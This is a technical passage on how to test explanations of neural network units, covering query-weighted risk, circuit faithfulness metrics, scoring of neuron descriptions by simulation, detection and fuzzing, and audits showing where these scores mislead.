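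Boge and Mosig accept simplification. They agree that every representation is accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others, and that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. They differ from Páez on what to do when two explanations fit the known cases equally well but cannot both be true. Páez would accept either if it approximates the system and people can use it. Boge and Mosig would accept neither until they had found an experiment in which the two predict different results. They insist on this most for explanations of the world behind the data, such as the biology of a tumour, but the toy network shows why it matters for internal units too. No experiment on inputs can distinguish the simple rule from the true account of the two neurons, but setting the first neuron to zero can. The rule is enough for someone who only needs the network's answers, but anyone who plans to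 change a neuron needs an explanation that has passed that kind of experiment.

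## Turning an explanation into claims that can fail

An experiment can count against an explanation only if someone has worked out beforehand what it predicts. A phrase such as "# in Python comments" can be read in several ways, and a researcher who chooses a reading after seeing the results can usually find one that fits.

### What to decide before the test

The researcher needs to identify the unit without relying on its description, for example by its layer and number in a particular version of a model. Calling it "the neuron for Python comments" assumes the description is correct, which is what the test is supposed to check.

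The range of inputs a claim covers matters just as much. Finding that the neuron is also active on cooking times in French recipes counts against the description only if the claim covers recipes. Joshi and colleagues' checklist for interpretability claims includes a line for scope. Their example limits a finding to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks.

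The interpretation comes next, including the cut-off above which the neuron counts as active. Writing out its predictions is safer than relying on careful verbs alone, because even a paper about precise wording can use the same verb for claims of different strengths. When Joshi and colleagues graded the wording of published claims, they treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, but their checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

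The researcher then lists the queries that the explanation should answer and specifies who or what will answer them. Someone has to interpret a written explanation to get predictions from it, and two readers may disagree about whether the "#" in a colour code such as "#ff0000" fits the description. If a language model interprets the description, the experiment tests both together, and a mistake could come from either. An explanation that can be run as a program doesn't need a reader, but the researcher still has to specify which of its quantities correspond to which quantities in the network.

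Finally, the researcher fixes an error measure and a passing score. An invented claim about the "#" neuron might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron 431 in layer 6 of a named version of a model |
| Inputs | Python files that nobody used when writing the description |
| Interpretation | The activation is above 1 on a token if and only if the token is a "#" that opens a comment |
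| Queries | Is the neuron active on this token? Would it still be active if the "#" stood inside quotation marks? |
| Reader | A named language model that sees the description and the file but no activations |
| Error measure | The share of wrong answers, with half the weight on tokens where the neuron is active or the description fits |
| Passing score | At most 10% |

This claim would be false if the neuron were often active on colour codes. Activity on recipes wouldn't refute it, and neither would any result from switching the neuron off, because the list contains no query about that.

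### Queries, admissible explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts most of these decisions into one formula. It treats the network together with its input distribution as a causal system, written $\mathfrak{C}$. A query $q$ has a true answer, $q(\mathfrak{C})$, which researchers can find by running the network, with an intervention if the query calls for one. An explanation $e$ gives its own answer, $S_e(q)$. The researcher then chooses three things:

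- $\mu$, a probability distribution over queries, which fixes what the explanation has to answer and how much each query counts;
- $\mathcal{E}$, the class of admissible explanations, such as short descriptions or small subnetworks;
- $D$, a measure of the discrepancy between two answers.

The risk of an explanation is its expected discrepancy on a query drawn from $\mu$:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

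Researchers estimate the risk by averaging over a finite sample of queries. The best explanation is the one in $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, no explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ describes the network well, so a more careful search of that class won't help. People with different purposes can choose different queries, but once they have fixed all three ingredients, the network determines each explanation's risk. If the explanation is a text, they also have to fix the reader, because $S_e$ depends on who interprets the words.

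Probe accuracy gives one special case of this risk. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Here $\mathcal{E}$ contains linear classifiers, every query in $\mu$ is observational, and $D$ can be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is then one minus the accuracy, so a probe that is right 85% of the time has a risk of 0.15. Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information, because no query in $\mu$ tests that.

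Circuit faithfulness fits the same formula. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out some task. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible circuits. The network's answer is its usual probability distribution over outputs, $p$, and the circuit's answer is the distribution $p_c$ that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

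$$D(p, p_c) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_c(y)},$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that there are two possible outputs, and that the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 and the circuit gives it 0.6. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.09. A measure that only compared the most likely outputs would find no error at all.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this divergence to measure faithfulness, and measures sufficiency, necessity and minimality separately. Sufficiency is how well the circuit does the task when activations outside it are replaced with activations from other inputs. Necessity is whether performance collapses when only the circuit is removed. Minimality is the share of the network's connections that the circuit contains. A good score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

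The ablation method also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The score depended on whether the researchers ablated components or connections, and on whether they substituted an average activation or one from another prompt. When they used an average, the score also rose with the number of prompts averaged. One version gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole network did. Anyone who claims that a circuit is "90% faithful" therefore has to specify the ablation method.

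### Low risk and sound inference

We suggest that the risk can serve as a measure of faithfulness, since Contessa did not propose one. Suppose the user's interpretation licenses an answer to every query in $\mu$, and $D$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Each answer is then the conclusion of a valid inference, and the risk is the weighted share of those inferences that are unsound.

The weights also deal with the earlier case, where a neuron's wrong label counted as 98% faithful. The label's risk is 0.02 if all 1,000 tokens count equally, but 0.5 if the 20 tokens where the neuron is active or the label fits together carry half the weight.

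Low risk is a weaker condition than complete faithfulness, because an explanation with zero risk can still support any number of false conclusions if $\mu$ gives no weight to the queries that would expose them.

The formula also assumes that a reader can answer every query from the explanation, but a description of what activates a unit isn't enough to answer a query about ablation. To include such a query, a tester can count the missing answer as an error or let the reader guess. Lucky guesses lower the risk without a valid inference, so it is better to report them separately.

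### A network with a duplicate unit

The two-node network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which illustrated redundancy earlier, also shows how much depends on $\mu$. We call its input $a$ and the two units that copy it $u$ and $w$. The output is $\max(u, w)$. We will score an explanation of our own, "the output follows $u$", which we take to mean that the output equals $u$, whether $u$ has its normal value or one that a researcher has given it.

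There are two observational queries, one for each input, and four interventional queries, which set $u$ to 0 or 1 for each input.

| Query | Network's output | Explanation's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = 1$, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a = 0$, set $u$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = 0$, set $u$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a = 1$, set $u$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
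| $a = 1$, set $u$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation fails when $a$ is 1 and $u$ is set to 0, because $w$ keeps the output at 1. If the two kinds of query have equal weight, the risk is

$$L_\mu(e) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{0}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.125.$$

More generally, let $\lambda$ be the weight on interventional queries, $p$ the probability that $a$ is 1, and $s$ the probability that an intervention sets $u$ to 0, whatever the input. The risk is then $\lambda p s$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

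| Choice of $\mu$ | Risk |
|---|---|
| Observational queries only | 0 |
| Equal weight on the two kinds of query | 0.125 |
| The same, but $a$ is 1 for 90% of inputs | 0.225 |
| Equal weight on all six queries | 0.167 |
| The four interventional queries only | 0.25 |
| Only the two interventions that change the value of $u$ | 0.5 |
| Only the query with $a = 1$ and $u$ set to 0 | 1 |

With a passing score of 0.15, the explanation passes if the two kinds of query have equal weight but fails if the six individual queries have equal weight. Both choices look reasonable, so two honest researchers could reach opposite results. Two of the interventions are also much easier tests than they look, because they set $u$ to the value it already has. A tester who includes many such interventions will make the explanation look better without learning anything new.

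The usual faithfulness score would not reveal the problem. If we treat $u$ as a circuit and ablate $w$ by setting it to 0, the output still equals $a$, so the circuit reproduces the network perfectly. The same is true of $w$ alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works this out in detail and finds that adding interventions on both nodes leaves only the circuit that contains both. An explanation is identifiable if the set of queries singles it out in this way, and a low risk doesn't guarantee that it is.

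Even with $\mu$ fixed, two explanations can have the same risk and contradict each other about what $u$ does. Consider a rival explanation, "the output follows $a$, and changing $u$ makes no difference". It is wrong only when $a$ is 0 and $u$ is set to 1, so with equal weight on the two kinds of query its risk is also 0.125. The original explanation would mislead someone who wants to turn the output off by setting $u$ to 0, and the rival would mislead someone who wants to turn it on by setting $u$ to 1. In each case, the other explanation gives the right prediction.

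### Choosing the queries

Observational queries are easy to run, but the philosopher James Woodward's manipulationist account of explanation gives a good reason to test interventions too. On this account, an explanation shows how things would have been different under other conditions. It needs a generalisation that relates changes in a cause to changes in an effect. The generalisation must fit the actual case at least approximately, and it must correctly predict the effect's new value under at least one intervention on the cause that would change the effect.

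By this standard, "the output follows $u$" explains the output when $a$ is 0 but not when $a$ is 1. When $a$ is 0, the output is 0, and setting $u$ to 1 would change it to 1, as the explanation predicts. When $a$ is 1, no change to $u$ would change the output, so $u$ can't explain why the output is 1. The observational queries don't reveal this failure, because the explanation answers them all correctly.

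The account also rules out a list of results that doesn't generalise. A table of the results of 100 ablations would have zero risk on those 100 queries but couldn't be used to predict the next one. The test therefore has to include cases that the writer of the explanation didn't have. How general the explanation is also matters. In a standard example, a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was scarlet" fits what happened but wrongly implies that the pigeon wouldn't peck at a crimson card, whereas "because the card was red" is correct for both cards.

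Boge and Mosig argued that the most useful queries are those on which plausible explanations disagree. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a mechanism for gender in machine translation that may respond to gender directly or use professions as a proxy for it. Repeating the analysis supports both readings, and only inputs unlike the original data can distinguish them. Researchers could try a sentence about a male nurse, for example. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about labels. If all the honest texts in a dataset are also formal, a feature labelled "honesty" might equally well be a feature for formality, and more queries from the same dataset won't show which it is.

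Beyond that, the right queries depend on what the user wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations have no single correct level of precision, and that choosing a measure of precision is a value judgement. Crude steering may need only a rough account, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a far more exact one. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation's outputs match the network's, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A user who cares about explanatory faithfulness has to include queries about those activations in $\mu$.

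In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues also let the user set the passing score. They adapt the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory should fit the observable facts, and that scientists may choose among theories that fit by how useful they are. Their "theory of a black box" must agree with every observation so far, be open to revision, and predict new cases well enough for its user, for example by exceeding an accuracy set in advance.

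This is sensible for predicting outputs, but the simple rule for the toy network would pass too. Matching outputs doesn't establish matching reasoning, so Müller and colleagues build their rules only from input features that a separate explanation method marks as important. Their rules then depend on that method, which would need its own test.

### Choosing queries that flatter an explanation

A tester who picks the queries can pick easy ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its framework doesn't prevent this, but says researchers must declare their choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding. They needn't write out $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ in symbols, but they should be able to state them when asked. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses.

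The reply is only partly convincing. If a researcher reports a risk of 0 for "the output follows $u$" and declares that every query was observational, readers can see what is missing, but they can't see that the researcher tried five other sets of queries and dropped them. Declaring the choice of queries before the test deals with more of the problem. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can register error measures and decision thresholds in advance, just as they register statistical tests. It also asks them to disclose their pilot work, including how many versions of a prompt they tried and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. Dishonest researchers can still lie, but they take a bigger risk when there is a record to check. The proposal concerns experiments with AI agents, but nothing in it is specific to them.

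*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied the idea to interpretability by setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody could quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Some of its most useful results came from failures. For instance, a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of replacing an activation was negatively correlated with the measured effects near the end of training.

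A passing score fixed in advance can still be too low. In the example with the duplicate unit, a passing score of 0.2 would accept both "the output follows $u$" and the rival explanation that gives $u$ no role. It is better to require an explanation to beat the best simple alternative by a stated margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that not just any set of connections that size would have done as well, though random sets are not strong competition.

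Researchers can also publish the answer to every query along with the average. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own, as they can with the six answers for the duplicate unit.

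## Testing a written description of a single unit

Researchers can test whether a written description predicts when a unit is active, and whether it predicts what happens when they change the unit. Descriptions have done much better on the first test than on the second.

### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the first test at OpenAI. They used GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller one. Their method, simulation scoring, has four steps:

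1. Researchers run GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. GPT-4 reads the five excerpts with the highest activations and writes a description of what activates the neuron.
3. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads the description and ten excerpts without seeing any activations. Five of these excerpts contain very high activations, and the other five are a random sample. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
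4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active, but the correlation is still about 0.97 because high activations dominate the result. Predicting 5 instead of 10 would give the same score, because correlation ignores scale.

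In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recalculated the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and found an average of 0.16. OpenAI could raise scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its description, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

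A low score may mean that the description is poor, the simulator is poor, or the neuron is too complicated for any short description. The simulator clearly affects the score. When Chen gave the same descriptions and excerpts to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.20. With the descriptions shuffled among the neurons, Jev's average fell to 0.02, so Jev was using information in the descriptions.

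The mixture of excerpts also affects the score. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active excerpts first. Chen found that a rule predicting 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else scores 0.23, which is better than GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't receive the excerpts in this order, so it can't have used the rule. But a simulator can evidently score quite well by identifying the active excerpts, without identifying which tokens in them activate the neuron.

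### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator makes a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a learned feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a description is mainly useful for separating text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

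In detection, a language model reads the description and several excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are highlighted, and the model classifies whether they match the description. The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature is active only on the "#" of Python comments, the description "the # symbol" could score well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token. It would score worse in detection if some of the inactive excerpts contained hashtags.

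Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Tests of this kind are now common. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used one to evaluate a new kind of network. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then used each description to classify 20 new excerpts, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time.

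This accuracy is less useful than it sounds for finding active excerpts in ordinary text, where they are rare. Suppose that a neuron is active on one excerpt in 1,000, and that predictions based on the description are right for 86.6% of active excerpts and 86.6% of silent ones. In a million excerpts, these predictions would flag 866 of the 1,000 active ones, along with about 134,000 silent ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged excerpts would be active.

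Sampling excerpts at their natural frequency isn't a good solution either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random test set may contain no excerpts that activate the feature, so even a wrong description could pass. Testers therefore need to add excerpts that do activate it and then correct for the oversampling.

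Zhang and Wang also object to weighting all features equally in an average. In the autoencoders they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were also harder to interpret. An average over all features can therefore look good even when the features that matter most have poor descriptions.

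The way testers prepare excerpts can also give away the answer. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most active excerpts were 17 tokens long, with the highest activation exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted, without reading the description, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive excerpts) of 0.98. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the program's code.

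This doesn't prove that the models used the shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. Chen also had Jev simulate 49 features on excerpts with the peak in the middle and on excerpts cut at random positions. The scores were lower on the randomly cut excerpts but ranked the features in a similar order. We think this is reason to distrust the size of a score more than comparisons between descriptions. On the randomly cut excerpts, Jev scored 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones. That difference is much better evidence for the descriptions than the high scores on the easier excerpts are.

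### Errors that a test can miss

Suppose that a researcher tests a description on 10,000 strings. The neuron is active on 40 of them, the description fits 60, and 30 strings are in both groups. Precision is the share of fitting strings on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of active strings that the description fits. The F1 score combines them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{60} = 0.50, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.75}{0.50 + 0.75} = 0.60.$$

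The description makes 40 mistakes. On 30 strings it wrongly predicts activity, and on 10 it misses activity that is there.

Now suppose the researcher looks only at the ten strings with the highest activations, and the description fits all of them. The description gets a perfect score. This test can't include the 30 false alarms, because the neuron doesn't activate on those strings. It also leaves out the 10 misses, because they are among the weaker activations.

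Adding a few random strings hardly helps. If the test consists of the five strongest strings and five random ones, the random strings will include none of the 40 mistakes about 98% of the time, and the description will get a perfect score. Yet over all 10,000 strings, the correlation between fitting the description and activating the neuron is 0.61. The research group EleutherAI makes the same criticism of detection and fuzzing when their inactive examples are random.

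Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proposed two quick checks for a scoring method. One makes a correct description too narrow by deleting half of its matches at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding wrong matches. A good score should fall both times. The same changes can be made to the invented description:

| Description | Strings it fits | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
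|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Half the matches deleted | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 60 wrong matches added | 120 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Precision doesn't change when the description becomes too narrow, and recall doesn't change when it becomes too broad, but F1 falls in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods against both kinds of error, and only five passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as simulation scoring does.

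Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a unit's strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out text that doesn't activate the unit, but their accuracy dropped quickly on weaker activations. Showing the describing model examples from the whole range of activations improved coverage, though it sometimes made the descriptions too broad.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) scores a description separately for different faults. "Clarity" measures whether text written to match the description activates the unit. "Responsiveness" measures whether natural text that matches the description activates the unit more than other text does, and "purity" measures whether only matching text activates it strongly. The paper applies these scores to descriptions of neurons in a Llama model, written by an explainer that other researchers had trained to do well in simulation. Many descriptions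 had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, but worse purity.

### An audit of the most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best-scoring descriptions from OpenAI's project were as good as their scores suggested. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (about 0.6% of the total) whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

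In what the researchers call the observational mode, a description is taken to mean that the neuron is active on all strings that fit it and on no others. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether this text fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

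The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. Randomly assigned descriptions had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions were informative. But they were wrong too often to rely on. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

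The simulation scores of these 300 neurons didn't help to tell better descriptions from worse ones, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores were high, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, but users are most likely to trust descriptions with high scores. Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two measures with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description's predictions are wrong, but random excerpts so rarely contain "2001" that it will usually get a perfect simulation score.

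They also tried using several neurons with similar descriptions to predict whether a string would fit those descriptions. With 16 such neurons, a simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.73. With 16 random neurons, it reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from using more neurons rather than from their descriptions.

In the intervention mode, a description is a claim that the neuron carries a concept from the input to the output. The researchers need a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then perform an interchange by inserting the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of interchanges that produce the expected answer.

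Huang and colleagues tested the concepts of numbers, verbs, times and locations, which account for 27% of the descriptions, or about 80,000 neurons. They designed two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers and naming capitals for locations. Because a single neuron might have too little effect, they replaced the activations of groups of neurons, ranging from the top 1% in a layer to all of them. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for a matching description, by how selectively the neuron's activations followed the relevant words, and at random.

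On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. The descriptions worked somewhat better for numbers, but still much worse than choosing by activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activations accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers never found a task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

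This result doesn't refute the descriptions as descriptions of what activates a neuron. OpenAI had acknowledged that they left out the neuron's effect. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or might help it to count sentences. The swap is also a hard test, since a neuron that made 2001 somewhat more likely without changing the answer would count as a failure. What the experiment does refute is the assumption that a reader can use these descriptions to find the neurons worth changing. The activations contained useful information about this, but GPT-4's descriptions had lost most of it. (The activation ranking did have an advantage, because it used the words in the test inputs.)

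Huang and colleagues end the study by questioning whether natural language is suited to these descriptions. It is unclear, for example, whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Readers can't clear up a stored description by asking what it means, as they could in conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest using a programming language or another formal notation instead. They also doubt that single neurons are the right units to describe, for the same reasons that led other researchers to sparse autoencoders.

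### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Later work tried to fix the second problem by describing what a unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and that promotes words about war. Neither the text nor the effect explains the feature alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

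They compared three sources for a description. The usual source is the text with the highest activations. Another, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction as if it were the activation vector at the end of the network and reads off which tokens it would make more or less likely. This takes one matrix multiplication:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the network's last rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each token. The third source, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. For each source, a language model turns the examples or tokens into a description.

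For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature, and separately with each of two random features, to produce three sets of texts. A language model then had to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

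Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and the two output-based kinds usually did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources generally did best on both. However, both tests are easy. A description that is much too broad can pass the input test, and to pass the output test, a description only has to match its own feature better than two random ones. Even so, the best combinations passed the output test only about two-thirds of the time for features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and 45–50% of the time for features of the layers' own outputs.

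The output-based methods also helped with features that had seemed useless. Prompts based on the features' output descriptions activated 576 of 1,850 features in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B that had never been active on Neuronpedia's data. Many of those prompts were just the start-of-text marker followed by one ordinary token.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier proposed intervention scoring, which compares text that a model writes with and without a change to the feature. If $z$ is the description, the score is

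$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that a second language model gives to the description after reading the text. A positive score means that the changed text makes the description easier to predict. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One example was a feature that made the model write words about reputation, although no simple kind of input activated it. A low fuzzing score may therefore only mean that the description is about the wrong end of the feature.

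Puri and colleagues use steering for a fourth score, which they call faithfulness, in a narrower sense than ours. It measures how far steering can increase the share of texts that contain the described concept:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

$R_0$ is the share with the unit's activation at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any steering strength. If the share rises from 20% to 40%, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average score was about 0.01 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and about 0.17 for learned features. Part of the difference may come from the method, which multiplied each neuron's current activation but set features to multiples of their highest recorded activation. A unit that suppresses a concept would score zero even with a perfect description.

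A strong association with a task cannot replace these experiments. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) picked the ten features with the largest coefficients for each task and steered each one slightly in both directions. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects. Depending on the setting, 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, so someone who relied on them to make an answer more likely would often have made it less likely.

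### Descriptions that hold on one dataset only

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron that seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most included one about Eric Clapton and one about Johnny Cash. On Wikipedia, however, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

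This neuron wasn't unusual. The researchers studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on four datasets and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two people judged whether the ten sentences in each set had something in common, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to expect to be meaningful. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions of its activation space, so the pattern changes with the dataset.

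A new sample from the same dataset won't reveal this problem. The sign to look for is a sharp drop in precision or recall on a different corpus. (A related worry is that, in many settings, such scores can't tell trained networks from random ones, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.)

### Wording that leaves room to guess

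A vague description can score well because the simulator can use general patterns in language to fill in what the description leaves out. Given "mentions of pizza and related food items", it may predict from the other words in an excerpt that the neuron is active on "mozzarella" but not on "salad". If that prediction is correct, it raises the description's score. Puri and colleagues note that simulation tends to favour broad descriptions. They also found this problem with a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". The description sounds close, but someone who used it to write new examples would mostly write about clothing.

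Examples just outside the description expose this kind of fault. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write prompts that should activate a feature, and also closely related prompts that shouldn't. If $P$ is the first set, $B$ the second, $f(x)$ the activation on prompt $x$ and $\tau$ the cut-off, the two scores are

$$\text{Act} = \frac{|\{x \in P : f(x) > \tau\}|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{|\{x \in B : f(x) \le \tau\}|}{|B|}.$$

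For "# in Python comments", $B$ could contain hashtags and colour codes. A neuron that is active on every "#" would have a perfect Act score but a very low Bnd score. If nobody can decide what belongs in $B$, the description is too vague, and the researcher learns this before running the test.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) took up the idea of a more formal notation in *Semantic Regexes*. In their language, one symbol matches an exact string, another all the forms of a word, and a third a whole category such as colours. Writers can combine these symbols and restrict them to a context. The resulting descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the standard methods. The notation removes only some of the ambiguity, because a reader still has to decide what counts as a colour or a political context.

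### Other units that compensate

In the network with a duplicate unit, the copy that hid the effect of an ablation was active all along. A backup can also be silent until the network needs it. Imagine a network with input $a$ and units

$$u = a, \qquad w = \max(0,\; a - u),$$

whose output is $u + w$. When $a$ is 1, $u$ is 1 and $w$ is 0, so $u$ produces the whole output. But when someone sets $u$ to 0, $w$ rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. An ablation suggests that $u$ does nothing, although it did all the work in the original run.

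Recording the other units reveals a backup of this kind, because $w$ changes when $u$ does. The researcher can then hold $w$ at its original value of 0 and set $u$ to 0 again, and this time the output falls to 0. A duplicate doesn't change when the researcher switches off the other unit, so the only way to find it is to switch off both.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found three features that could each be suppressed alone without damaging the model's writing. Suppressing all three together made the model produce placeholder text, even on unrelated tasks. The damage to unrelated tasks makes the result harder to interpret, because pushing three features at once may disrupt the model generally. They therefore also steer along random directions of matching size.

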